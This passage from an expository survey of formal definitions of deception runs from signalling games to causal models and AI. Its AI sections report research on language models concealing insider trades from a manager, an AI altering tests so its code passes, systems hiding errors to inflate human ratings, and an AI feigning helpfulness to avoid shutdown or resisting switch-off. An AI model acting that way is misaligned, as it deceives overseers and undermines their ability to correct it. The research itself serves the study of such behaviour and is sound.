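The programs learn as if they were drawing balls from urns. The monitor has one urn for each condition of the machine, each holding a green ball and a red ball. The controller has one urn for each colour of light, each holding a "run" ball and a "stop" ball. When the programs score, each puts back the ball it drew and adds another of the same kind.

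On the first day the machine is sound, the monitor draws green, the controller draws "run", and they score. Green now has probability 2/3 when the machine is sound, and "run" has probability 2/3 when the light is green. If the machine is faulty, the controller would now stop it only one time in three after a green light but half the time after a red one, so red tends to gain balls in the urn for faulty machines. If learning continues this way, green comes to mean "sound" and red "faulty". Different draws on the first day could have given the colours the opposite meanings.

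The process depends on a common interest. Zack Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, points out that if the sender scored whenever the receiver was wrong, any useful link between states and signals would lose the sender points, and the sender would learn to break it. He also describes a problem this model creates for the idea of lying. If someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time, he may be lying one time in five, or he may be correctly using a word that means "probably a dog".

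### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms measures the information that a signal $m$ carries about a state $q$ by how much it changes the state's probability:

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if it makes it less likely, and each doubling of the probability adds one bit. For the sellers who lie about faulty machines one time in five, the figures are:

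| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Posterior after "sound" | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Information in "sound" (bits) | +1.18 | −1.14 |
| Posterior after "faulty" | 0 | 1 |
| Information in "faulty" (bits) | −∞ | +0.51 |

Weighting the two figures for "sound" by the posteriors gives 0.68 × 1.18 − 0.32 × 1.14, or about 0.45 bits. This is the information the word gives the buyer overall. It is the same whether the seller is honest or lying, so detecting deception requires looking at the actual state.

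Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. He counts misinformation as deception if senders use it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. According to *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis, 2019), Skyrms measures benefit and expense against what each side would have received if the receiver had known the state.

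The seller's lie meets every condition. It lowers the buyer's probability of "faulty" from 0.70 to 0.32, leads her to buy a machine she would have refused if informed, and leaves her with a bad machine. The firefly's flash also qualifies, at least when the imitation is new. In Davis's version, a male expects a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. If only mates have flashed until now, a flash makes him certain of a mate, so he assigns zero probability to the predator in front of him. Theorists disagree about the later stage, when males have adjusted to the imitators.

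Skyrms judges deception against the receiver's prior beliefs, a standard Sobel rejected. A message that raises the receiver's probability for the truth and lowers it for every alternative can therefore be deceptive in Sobel's sense but not in Skyrms's.

### When probabilities are misleading

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they reject his tests for both properties. Their counterexample to his test for misleading signals is a street performer's game with a ball under one of three cups. A player turns over the third cup and finds it empty, so her probabilities for the ball's location go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and she now thinks it more likely to hold the ball, so by Skyrms's definition, seeing an empty cup has misinformed her.

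Two changes in probability can also each count as misinformation under the definition even though together they make the probabilities more accurate. Suppose the ball is under the first cup. A change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) counts as misinformation because it raises the probability of the second cup, and a further change to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) counts because it raises the probability of the third. Together, the two changes raise the probability of the first cup and lower the probabilities of the other two.

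Skyrms described a game in which every signal rules out a false state, and used it to argue, against Kant, that universal deception could be an equilibrium. Fallis and Lewis reply that the game contains no deception, because every signal in it makes the receiver's probabilities more accurate.

In their repair, a signal is misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. There are several ways to measure inaccuracy. The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the truth, and the penalty is $-\log_2 P(\text{truth})$. The Brier rule adds up the squared differences between the receiver's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the truth and 0 for everything else. If the ball is under the second cup, the penalties are:

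| Probabilities | Logarithmic penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (7/9, 2/9, 0) | 2.17 | 1.21 |

Under both rules, a change from the first row to the second is an improvement, and a change from the first to the third is misleading. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the rules, because both give the same results for their examples.

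A lie can lower one measure of a belief's inaccuracy while raising another. In a comment on Davis's essay, a reader describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest name the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a lying witness says "south". The seeker now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, so she walks the wrong way, although the probability she gives the truth has risen from 1/4. The logarithmic penalty falls from 2 to 1.58, while the Brier penalty rises from 0.75 to 0.89. The Brier penalty fits better with the intuition that she was misled. But it would be the same if the lie had sent her east, which would have been a smaller detour, because neither rule accounts for how bad each mistake is for her.

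Whether a signal counts as misleading can also depend on how finely the modeller divides the states. Suppose a machine is sound, has a broken gearbox or has a broken pump, each with probability 1/3. Sellers say "the gearbox is fine" whenever that is true, and otherwise keep quiet. The remark raises the buyer's probability that the machine is sound from 1/3 to 1/2, so she buys it. If the pump is broken, the remark has led her to make a bad purchase, but it has also raised her probability for the actual fault from 1/3 to 1/2. On Fallis and Lewis's account, the seller has therefore not misled her. If the model has only two states, sound and faulty, the same remark lowers her probability for the true state from 2/3 to 1/2, so the seller has misled her. The two-state model seems better for a buyer who would refuse a machine with either fault, but accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer it.

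### When a benefit explains the signal

A definition of deception that doesn't require intention needs another way to distinguish deception from accident. A benefit to the sender may explain why a misleading signal keeps occurring, but Fallis and Lewis argue that passing Skyrms's test for benefit does not guarantee that it does. Their example involves mating animals, but the payoffs also fit a sale in which the buyer can hire the machine instead of buying it. The seller's payoff is listed first, and the two conditions are equally likely.

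| Machine | She buys | She refuses | She hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Faulty | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

If the machine is sound, the seller says "sound" 3/4 of the time and otherwise says nothing. If it is faulty, he says "sound" 3/8 of the time, admits the fault 3/8 of the time and says nothing the rest of the time. The buyer does best to buy when he says "sound", refuse when he admits the fault and hire when he says nothing.

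When the seller lies about a faulty machine, he gets 4 and the buyer gets 0. Had she known about the fault, he would have got 0 and she would have got 10. Skyrms's definition therefore counts the lie as deception, but it could simply be a mistake, since the seller would have got 12 by keeping quiet. His average payoff with a faulty machine is 4.5, so lying does worse than average, and any learning process that favours above-average behaviour will make it rarer.

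Another of Fallis and Lewis's games, applied to the monitor and the controller, shows that Skyrms's test also misses cases. The machine is now equally likely to be sound, have a loose belt or have a broken gearbox, but the monitor still has only two lights. It starts by showing green for sound machines and red for the rest. The controller runs the machine on green and overhauls it on red. An overhaul is excessive for a loose belt, and the monitor scores only 2 for it. If the controller ran the machine with the loose belt instead, the monitor would score 5 and the controller 0. The monitor therefore learns to show green for some loose belts. When it does so two times in seven, a green light leaves the controller with probabilities of 7/9 for sound, 2/9 for a loose belt and 0 for a broken gearbox. If the belt is loose, those are the figures in the bottom row of the table of penalties, so the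 light is misleading.

Under Skyrms's definition this isn't deception, because the monitor would have scored 10 if the controller had known about the belt and tightened it. Fallis and Lewis would call it deception, because learning reinforces the misleading signal. They look for whatever keeps a signal in use, such as an equilibrium or a learning process, but they admit they can't yet turn this into necessary and sufficient conditions.

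Their account implies that the monitor becomes less deceptive as it misreports more. Once it shows green for more than half of all loose belts, green raises the probability of a loose belt above 1/3 and is no longer misleading by the logarithmic rule. By the Brier rule, green stops being misleading once the monitor shows it for about 73 per cent of loose belts.

Two other repairs classify the monitor differently. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2011 that deceptive uses of a signal are those that would undermine the signalling system if they became more common. The monitor's misreports don't meet this condition, because the controller has no better response to green even if the monitor shows it for every loose belt. In *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), Gregory McWhirter defines deception by comparing a sender's use of a signal with that of the whole population.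 He does this because a signal that all senders use for two states always raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain, though nobody is misusing it. But if every monitor learned to misreport loose belts at the same rate, none of them would be deceiving by his definition either.

Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* raises a broader objection to Skyrms's definition of deception and others like it. It treats a sender and receiver with partly different interests as jointly managing a communication channel, and argues that these definitions count some of their fully cooperative arrangements as deceptive.

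### What the signal is for

Whether the seller's lie in the hiring example is a mistake depends partly on what he did before. His new strategy gives him an average payoff of 8.3, which is more than the 6 he would have averaged by always revealing the machine's condition but less than the 12 he would have averaged by always keeping quiet.

Artiga and Paternotte (2018), in *Deception: a functional account*, define deception partly by the history of a trait or action. They take the function of a trait to be the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. A trait or action is deceptive if it misinforms another agent, or keeps that agent from acquiring some information, and doing so is its function. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms the group, but alarm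 calls exist because they have often been accurate, so the monkey is not deceiving. Human intentions can also give an action its function. When a seller lies to a buyer, the lie's function is to misinform the buyer because that is what the seller intends it to do.

This definition does not require the deceiver to benefit or the victim to be harmed. People tell white lies that help the hearer, sometimes at a small loss to themselves. Artiga and Paternotte imagine monkeys that can spot a new kind of predator and warn of it with the alarm call for a familiar one. The others flee in a way that doesn't quite suit the danger but is better than staying, while the caller draws attention to itself. Natural selection could still favour the call if it saved enough of the caller's relatives. Artiga and Paternotte found no case of such altruistic deception in nature, so the example tests the concept but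 doesn't show that biologists need it.

The definition also does not require a signal. The sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, looks like seaweed, and predators ignore it. On a common definition, a signal works because the receiver evolved a response to it. Predators evolved no response to sea dragons, so the resemblance is not a signal.

Relying on history has the awkward result that the first *Photuris* female to attract a male by a chance mutation did not deceive him, while her descendants deceive males with the same flash. Artiga and Paternotte accept this kind of result. They say that a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal is like a collective error, because the effect of the misuse does not yet explain why the misuse exists.

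Their 2018 definition doesn't specify what counts as misinformation, so it inherits the difficulties about accuracy. Their *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) defines a deceptive trait more specifically, as one whose function is to partly copy a model and so put the receiver in the same mental state the model would, but with false content. The stick insect, for example, makes a bird register a twig. This narrower definition excludes patterns that break up an animal's outline, which counted as deceptive in 2018, because they copy nothing.

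A signal can have "false content" only if it means something other than what it statistically indicates. Shea and colleagues propose that a signal's functional content consists of the states that help to keep its use stable, because both sides do better in them than they would without signals. A vervet monkey's alarm call can mean "snake" even if most calls are false alarms, because responding to it has helped the monkeys when there were snakes. The same applies to the sellers who face a cost of lying. After hearing "sound", the buyer assigns probability 0.5 to the machine being sound and 0.5 to it being faulty, and these probabilities are the word's informational content. But both sides gain only when the machine is sound, so if selection or learning maintains the equilibrium, the word's functional content is "sound", and the word is false when the machine is faulty.

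In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch (2014) proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. Fallis and Lewis accepted in 2019 that the firefly's flash does not mislead males who have adjusted to it, but in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) they develop their own account of content and argue that mimicry does mislead and deceive.

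### A functional definition for AI systems

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, adapt the biological approach to AI systems. At time $t$, a signaler sends a signal $Y_t$, and the receiver forms a belief $X_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The action brings the signaler an actual or potential benefit.
- The action is a rational response to the belief, allowing for the receiver's limited powers of reasoning.
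- The belief differs from the signaler's own belief, whether or not it is true.

Unlike Skyrms's definition, this one doesn't require the receiver to end up worse off, and the signaler's benefit may be only potential. It makes explicit that the signal works through a belief that the receiver then acts on. It also covers deception over time. Chen and colleagues call a series of signals sustained deception if it keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the signaler. An evaluator can therefore judge a whole conversation as well as single messages.

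The condition about the signaler's belief is the most questionable part of the definition. Sartre's prisoner meets it because the guards came to believe, correctly, that his comrade was in the cemetery, while he did not believe it. But the firefly has no beliefs that could differ from the male's, so the definition does not clearly cover the kind of case that inspired it. Chen and colleagues avoid attributing intentions to AI systems, but anyone applying the condition still has to establish what a system believes. Their account of sustained deception instead uses the truth as its standard, which gives a different result whenever the signaler is mistaken.

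Chen and colleagues also want to separate deception from hallucination, in which a language model produces false or unfounded content because of a gap in its abilities. A model that invents a reference because it has no access to the real one has made an error, even if the reference happens to impress the user. Hallucination becomes deception when the model consistently uses such inventions to gain trust or influence decisions.

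They propose three observable signs of this. The signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the model grows, it recurs and strengthens in similar situations, and it demonstrably affects the receiver's beliefs and actions and the model's gains. These signs largely replace the history that Artiga and Paternotte rely on, and researchers can look for them without reconstructing how the behaviour arose. They also exclude some cases that meet the three formal conditions, since almost any statement a user trusts could benefit the model that made it.

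The definition allows the receiver to be another program or an evaluation system. In one of the survey's examples, a model alters the tests for its code so that the code passes. A test script can hardly respond rationally to a belief, so the definition fits better if the receiver is a programmer who reads the test results. To check for the third sign, one could restore the original tests and see whether the programmer still accepted the code.

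## Causal and planning models of deceptive agents

Some AI researchers have built a full account of deception on comparisons like the one between the programmer's responses to the altered and original tests. They identify an agent's beliefs and intentions by how its choices would change if the world were different, which doesn't require examining its internal states. On this view, a buyer believes that a machine is sound if she buys it and would not have bought it had she known about a fault.

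### The war game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. They express this definition as conditions on a structural causal game, a diagram whose nodes represent chance events and the agents' decisions and payoffs. Arrows show what influences what, and what each agent observes before deciding.

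The main example has a defender and an attacker. The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only he knows which. He either defends his position or retreats. The attacker sees what he does, then either attacks or holds back. She scores 1 if she attacks a weak defender or holds back against a strong one. He scores 2 if she holds back, plus 1 if he defends when strong or retreats when weak.

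In one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if he retreats. A weak defender gets 2 by defending, but would be attacked and get only 1 if he retreated. The attacker can't do better either, because a defender who defends is still strong nine times out of ten.

| Term | Condition | When the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The agent acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. | She holds back, as she would from a strong defender, but would attack if she knew he was weak. She falsely believes he is strong. |
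| Intention | The agent chose its action in order to bring about the outcome. Had the outcome been guaranteed, it would have chosen differently. | If she were certain to hold back, he would retreat. He defends in order to prevent an attack. |
| Deception | The sender intends the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes φ, and the sender does not believe φ. | He deceives her about his strength. |

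The conditions exclude honest failures. A submarine that reports a minefield's position over a noisy line may send another submarine into the mines, but it did not intend to. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball "in" misleads the player, but he believes his own call.

Reading belief from behaviour also solves a problem that the logic BIC had with the buyer who is 68 per cent sure. She buys exactly as she would if she knew the machine was sound, so she believes that it is, and a lying seller can deceive her. However, this makes her beliefs depend on her payoffs. A cautious buyer who needs to be 90 per cent sure before she buys could hear the same claim, become 68 per cent sure and not believe that the machine is sound. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

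This account differs from Skyrms's on the war game. The attacker believes the defender is strong with probability 0.9 both before and after the defender acts, so the action carries no information and cannot be misinformation in Skyrms's sense. It is still deception under this account, because the defender hides a weakness that an honest retreat would have revealed.

The formal conditions are looser than the definition they translate. Suppose the buyer's cousin has convinced her that a faulty machine is sound, but she finds it too expensive. The seller, who knows about the fault, offers the same discount he would offer on a sound machine, and she buys. He intended her purchase, and she has a false belief that he does not share. He has therefore deceived her under these conditions, although the discount did not affect her belief. O'Neill's definition of deception had the same defect.

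The condition on the sender's own belief is odd too. A defender who always defends does not respond to his own strength, so under this definition he has no belief about it, even when he is strong and knows it. The conditions also cannot distinguish a seller who calls a machine sound to hide a fault from one who calls it sound without having switched it on.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, give an earlier definition that does not refer to beliefs or intentions. A sender has an incentive to deceive a receiver about a fact when observing the fact would both remove his influence on her decision and change what she decides. Their example is an AI system that may or may not share its overseer's aims, and always behaves helpfully so that she won't shut it down. They prove that when a sender in a two-player game has influence that the receiver's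 observing the fact would remove, he has an incentive to deceive if and only if his policy is not truthful. A truthful policy is one that leads the receiver to act as she would if she had seen the fact. The definition is deliberately broad, and even covers denying someone information that the sender does not have himself.

### How intention depends on causation

The 2023 account of intention followed work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, on which an agent intends the best possible outcome of whatever it sets out to influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this definition fails. A recommendation program has the goal of keeping its user watching, and can show him either what he likes or something addictive. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program but outside its control.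 On the older definition, the program intends him to watch only when he has fallen asleep.

Their replacement compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂ that it could have followed. The agent intends the outcomes Y in the situations W if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi|W}\big]$$

and no smaller choice of outcomes or situations would satisfy the inequality. The left side is the agent's average payoff. The right side is what it would get from the alternative if, in the situations W, the outcomes Y were guaranteed to turn out as they do under π.

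In the war game, always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. Honestly retreating when weak earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but it would earn 3.0, more than always defending, if the attacker were certain to spare a weak defender. So the defender intends the attacker to hold back when he is weak. He does not intend this when he is strong, because she would also hold back under the honest policy, so a guarantee would add nothing.

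Several results tie intention to causation:

- If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.
- An agent cannot intend an outcome that would be the same whatever policy it followed.
- An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through the outcome to its payoff. For any diagram with such a chain, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes the outcome intended.

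The same chain identifies instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to resist being switched off on the way.

All this refers to the agent's own model of the world, which an observer usually can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent finds the best policy after any change to its environment and departs from its usual policy only for a strictly better payoff.

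### Tests on trained agents and language models

One test case is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right ignored a coin that researchers placed directly in front of it and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin.

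The same paper applies the test to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical attention. When instructed to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 gave hints until the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

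These demonstrations each use a single conversation, and one shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." The added sentence also revealed what the text was about, so it changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4. Yet the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

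Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran more controlled tests on two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He measured how strongly a model favoured the truthful and the false answer before the software picked one at random. This matters because chance alone can produce what looks like deceit. If a program flipped one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so, it would trade and then deny it a quarter of the time.

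In his main experiment, a trading system called Alpha acts on a secret tip and must then say whether it received non-public information. The prompt states either that its manager, Amy, knows nothing about where the trade came from or that she already knows everything. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know than when she did. This is the comparison in the 2022 definition, between a receiver who has seen the fact and one who hasn't. The differences are good evidence that the chance to mislead Amy affected the answers.

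The effect was much larger for positively framed questions (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than for negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point). An agent that reliably found the best policy would not be so sensitive to phrasing, so the theorem linking behaviour to intention offers little support here.

Changing the payoffs raised further doubts about whether the models concealed the tip for the sake of the returns. Telling them to maximise returns increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen's increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have reduced concealment when it forfeited the gains. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models failed checks on whether they had registered the payoffs correctly.

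He also found that telling the models to falsely attribute the trade to public analysis raised concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and a motive to conceal. He concludes that his tests reveal causes of deceptive behaviour but do not show that the deceptive objective belongs to the model. However, the causal definitions apply to the coffee robot even though its goal also came from its designers.

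Beliefs are as hard to establish as intentions. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Asking a model later doesn't establish what it believed earlier. When Shkolnikov told his models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", their later answers ranged across all ten, because no particular choice existed until he asked. When the prompt contained a secret choice, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Because of difficulties like these, some researchers look for beliefs in a model's internal activity instead.

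### Training agents not to deceive

If an agent can intend to influence a receiver's decision only when a causal path runs through that decision to the agent's own payoff, cutting that path during training should prevent deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested this on two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. It worked in the war game, where the defender trained as though the attacker could not react to him and learned to retreat when weak.

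Their other game is like a seller advising a buyer on which of three machines suits her. He usually profits when she chooses the right one, but one time in ten he would earn more if she chose another. Without safeguards, he learned to give bad advice then, but her best policy was still to follow his advice. When the researchers cut the chain, he learned nothing, because he could profit only by influencing her.

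The alternative is a "shield", which checks each improved policy for deception in every possible situation and keeps the last safe policy if the new one fails. The shield produced the best honest policy in both games. It needs a safe policy to start from, and checking every situation is feasible only in very small games. Any fault in the definition of deception would also affect the shield, which might forbid the seller's innocent discount.

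### Measuring deception by its cost

Another approach measures how much a deception harms its victim. It uses partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which an agent acts step by step without seeing the whole state and updates its probabilities from its observations. *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (2020) feeds such an agent false observations and compares its deceived belief with the true one. The harm may appear later, for example as extra time spent wandering a maze.

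Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define deception through regret, the payoff a listener loses, and let the measure also reflect her beliefs and actions. Any such measure needs a baseline. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) compares the victim's action with that of a more sophisticated agent who can reason about the deceiver. One could also compare the listener with one who heard nothing, or with one who learned the truth.

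The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from a sound machine and loses 1 on a faulty one. The table shows her average regret per encounter, where a negative number means she did better than the standard.

| Market | Compared with hearing nothing | Compared with learning the truth | Compared with a shrewder listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers lie about one faulty machine in five, and she knows it | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0 |
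| Every seller says "sound", and she is credulous | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In the first market, the buyer does better by using the messages than by ignoring them, and no other way of responding to them would do better. Of the possible comparisons, only comparing her payoff with what she would get if she knew the truth reveals the 14 bad purchases in every 100 encounters. Calculating regret for each encounter separately would also reveal them, since each lie about a faulty machine leaves her 1 worse off than hearing nothing.

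Measuring regret does not require a theory of the sender's mind. But like Sobel's notion of damage, regret misses deception that happens to be harmless or helpful, which is a reason to measure beliefs as well as payoffs.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Developers often train AI systems on human ratings of their behaviour. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the raters see only part of that behaviour. In their opening example, a program that installs software hides an error message, and the rater prefers it to one that shows the same error.

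Let $J$ be a program's true average score and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the score it appears to deserve. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which raters overestimate it and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose three programs repair machines, and the raters see only their logs. The figures are invented.

| Program | True score | Overestimate | Underestimate | Apparent score |
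|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs carefully, keeps a brief log | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Suppresses error messages | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Takes time off repairs to write a full log | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Training on these ratings selects the program that suppresses errors, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation". If that program were unavailable, training would select the one with the full log, a failure they call "overjustification". That program deceives nobody, since the raters judge its work correctly, but it gives up real work to make a better impression.

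The equation shows why these are the only two possibilities. If one program looks better than another but is worse, its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger, so raters either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The argument involves only the raters' beliefs, so the program doesn't need to have beliefs or intentions. If the developers know what the raters can't see, they can sometimes correct for it, but Lang and colleagues describe cases in which the ratings fit several accounts of what people want.

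### Choosing a route that misleads

An agent can also deceive by the route it takes. The military theorists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley distinguished simulation (showing the false) from dissimulation (hiding the true). Both apply when an agent has to reach a goal while an observer tries to work out what that goal is.

Planners need a model of what the observer infers. In the version that Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, use, the probability of a goal $G$ when the agent has reached position $s$ is

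$$P(G \mid s) = \frac{e^{V_G(s)-V_G(s_0)}\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} e^{V_{G'}(s)-V_{G'}(s_0)}\,P(G')}$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting point and $V_G(s)$ measures how good position $s$ is for an agent heading for $G$. In the simplest case, where every move costs 1 and the observer expects the agent to travel efficiently, the exponent is how many moves closer to $G$ the agent has come.

Suppose the seller sends a driver to collect a machine, and a rival watches to learn which of two depots he uses. On the street grid, the true depot is two blocks west and four blocks north of the start, and the decoy is two blocks east and four north. The rival initially considers them equally likely. A common measure of deceptiveness is the probability of the most likely false goal minus that of the true goal, averaged over all the moves.

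| Route | Moves | Probability of the true depot after four moves | Average deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: 2 west, 4 north | 6 | 0.98 | −0.93 |
| Hiding the true: 4 north, 2 west | 6 | 0.50 | −0.29 |
| Showing the false: 1 east, 4 north, 3 west | 8 | 0.12 | +0.26 |

After one move east, the driver is one move closer to the decoy and one move further from the true depot, so the probability that he is heading for the true depot is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{1})$, or 0.12. The probability stays at 0.12 until he turns west. On both deceptive routes, the corner midway between the depots is the "last deceptive point", after which the true depot is more likely than the decoy.

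*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) classifies policies by what the observer concludes. A policy is diversionary if the observer is wrong in any way, targeted if the observer infers a particular false goal, and equivocal if the observer finds the true and false goals equally likely. Up to its last deceptive point, a route that shows a false goal is targeted, and one that hides the true goal is equivocal. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses linear programming to find the best deceptive strategy for larger problems with random events.

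The measure assumes a naive observer. A rival who knows that this driver always exaggerates will see him turn east and conclude that he is going west. The route that hides the true destination is more robust, because its first four moves give no clue to where he is going.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, tested two ways of hiding an agent's true goal. Their "ambiguity" agent picks moves that make progress towards its goal while keeping the observer as uncertain as possible. Their "irrationality" agent balances progress against behaviour that makes little sense for any goal. On 50 maps, average deceptiveness against a naive algorithm was −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity agent, and −0.13 and −0.009 for mild and strong versions of the irrationality agent. All differences from the honest agent were statistically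 significant. But every average was negative, so the agents obscured their goals without making a false one look likelier overall. The strong irrationality agent sometimes took a path more than four times as long as the honest agent's.

The researchers also showed partial routes to 69 people, who knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of a route, they guessed the destination little better than chance. On average, they thought early on that the honest agent was heading somewhere else, presumably because they expected a trick. However, participants had little at stake because they were paid a flat $4.

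In these studies the observer only watches. Suttle and colleagues let him interfere by removing roads or making them slower. Suppose the rival can close the approach road to one depot, which adds ten moves for a driver heading there, and must choose the depot after four moves. The open driver then needs 16 moves, the driver who hides his true destination needs 11 on average, and the driver who feigns a false one needs only 8. If the rival can wait until the seventh move, the feigning driver has revealed his destination and needs 18, while the others have already arrived. Suttle and colleagues' method chooses routes that give the observer little information to help him decide where to interfere. In their simulations, it produced quicker journeys than methods built for passive observers or plans that assume the worst, provided that the interference came during the critical period for deception.

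In *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021) object to making deceptiveness the goal, because a military planner wants a particular reaction from the enemy and a false belief is only a means to it. They propose that an agent should first work out which reactions would let it succeed, then which beliefs would produce them, and finally which of the enemy's uncertainties it could exploit. They offer a design rather than experiments. Applied to the example, it would have the driver take one of the six-move routes if the rival cannot close a road, because the two extra moves would then gain nothing.

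## Disinformation as a corrupted communication channel

The planning models describe how a deceiver should act. Other theories describe what a deceiver can do to information on its way to the receiver. They are based on the model of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. A sender turns a message into a signal, the signal passes through a channel such as a telephone wire, noise may distort it, and the receiver tries to recover the message. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Noise has no purpose in his model, but a deceiver can add to it deliberately.

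### The Borden–Kopp types

Around 2000, the mathematician Andrew Borden and Carlo Kopp independently developed a classification of deceptions based on Shannon's theory and published their work a month apart. In the Monash Lens article, Kopp describes four types. The last column of the table applies them to the sale of a faulty machine.

| Type | What the deceiver does | Kopp's examples | The seller |
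|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Buries the signal in noise | Camouflage; flooding an audience with irrelevant messages | Runs a loud compressor during the demonstration |
| Corruption | Replaces the signal with a convincing imitation | A sawfly that resembles a wasp; deepfakes | Forges an inspection certificate |
| Denial | Makes the channel unusable | Squid ink; blocking a website | Keeps the buyer's mechanic out of the workshop |
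| Subversion | Changes how the receiver processes the signal | Cuckoos that get other birds to feed their young; political spin | Persuades her that an oil leak is a sign of good lubrication |

Degradation makes the buyer uncertain if she hears something odd through the compressor's noise, and leads her to conclude that nothing is wrong if she doesn't. Subversion leaves the signal intact, so it can work with true statements alone. Deceivers often combine the types, as when a seller forges a certificate and also keeps the mechanic away.

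Denial fits awkwardly with Kopp's own definition of deception, which requires an aim to create or maintain a false belief. A predator blinded by ink knows that it can't see. Denial deceives only if the victim already had a false belief, or takes the lack of a signal as evidence that there is nothing to find.

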